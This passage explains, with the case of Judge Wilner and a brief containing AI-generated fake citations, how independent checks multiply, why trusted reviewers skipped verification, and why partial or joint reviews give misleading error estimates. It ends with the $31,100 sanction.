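Three steps came after the AI-written outline, but Wilner found that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the outline's research, so every wrong citation in it reached him. If each step had included an independent check that caught 80% of the wrong citations, the multiplication rule would predict that 0.8% of them would escape, or an average of 0.07 per brief with nine wrong citations.

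Each lawyer's trust was reasonable if another lawyer had done the check. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and knew its standards, and the partner had worked with the outline's author for years. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without special training, but that rule did not cover AI material from another firm. The outline's author did not tell the K&L Gates lawyers that he had used AI, and they did not ask whether he had.

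The associate's work also shows how a catch rate can be accurate for one source of errors and useless for another. He verified the cases he had found in a legal database but checked none of the citations that came from the outline. A test based on his own research might have found almost no errors.

Wilner was the first effective reviewer. He looked up several of the cited decisions and could not find one of them, or a passage that the brief quoted from another, so he asked the lawyers to check both. The revised brief they sent the same day removed those two problems but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Their email said the two references had been "inadvertently included".

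The two errors were a strong sign that there were more. If only two of the 27 citations had been wrong, someone who looked up five at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding both. If nine had been wrong, the chance of finding at least two would have been about 55%. These figures are only a guide because Wilner did not choose citations at random. The lawyers treated his findings as a complete list, even though they came from a partial check.

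Wilner then required a lawyer to check every citation. The partner and the associate each swore that they had done so personally, and each listed the same ten corrections, some of them only to page numbers. The two lists have almost identical wording, so the lawyers probably prepared them together. An overlap estimate requires separate reviews, so it probably doesn't apply here. It would give a total of 10 × 10 ÷ 10 = 10 errors, with none remaining.

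Wilner rejected the briefs, denied the plaintiff the documents she sought, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the invented authorities had at first persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included them in a judicial order.
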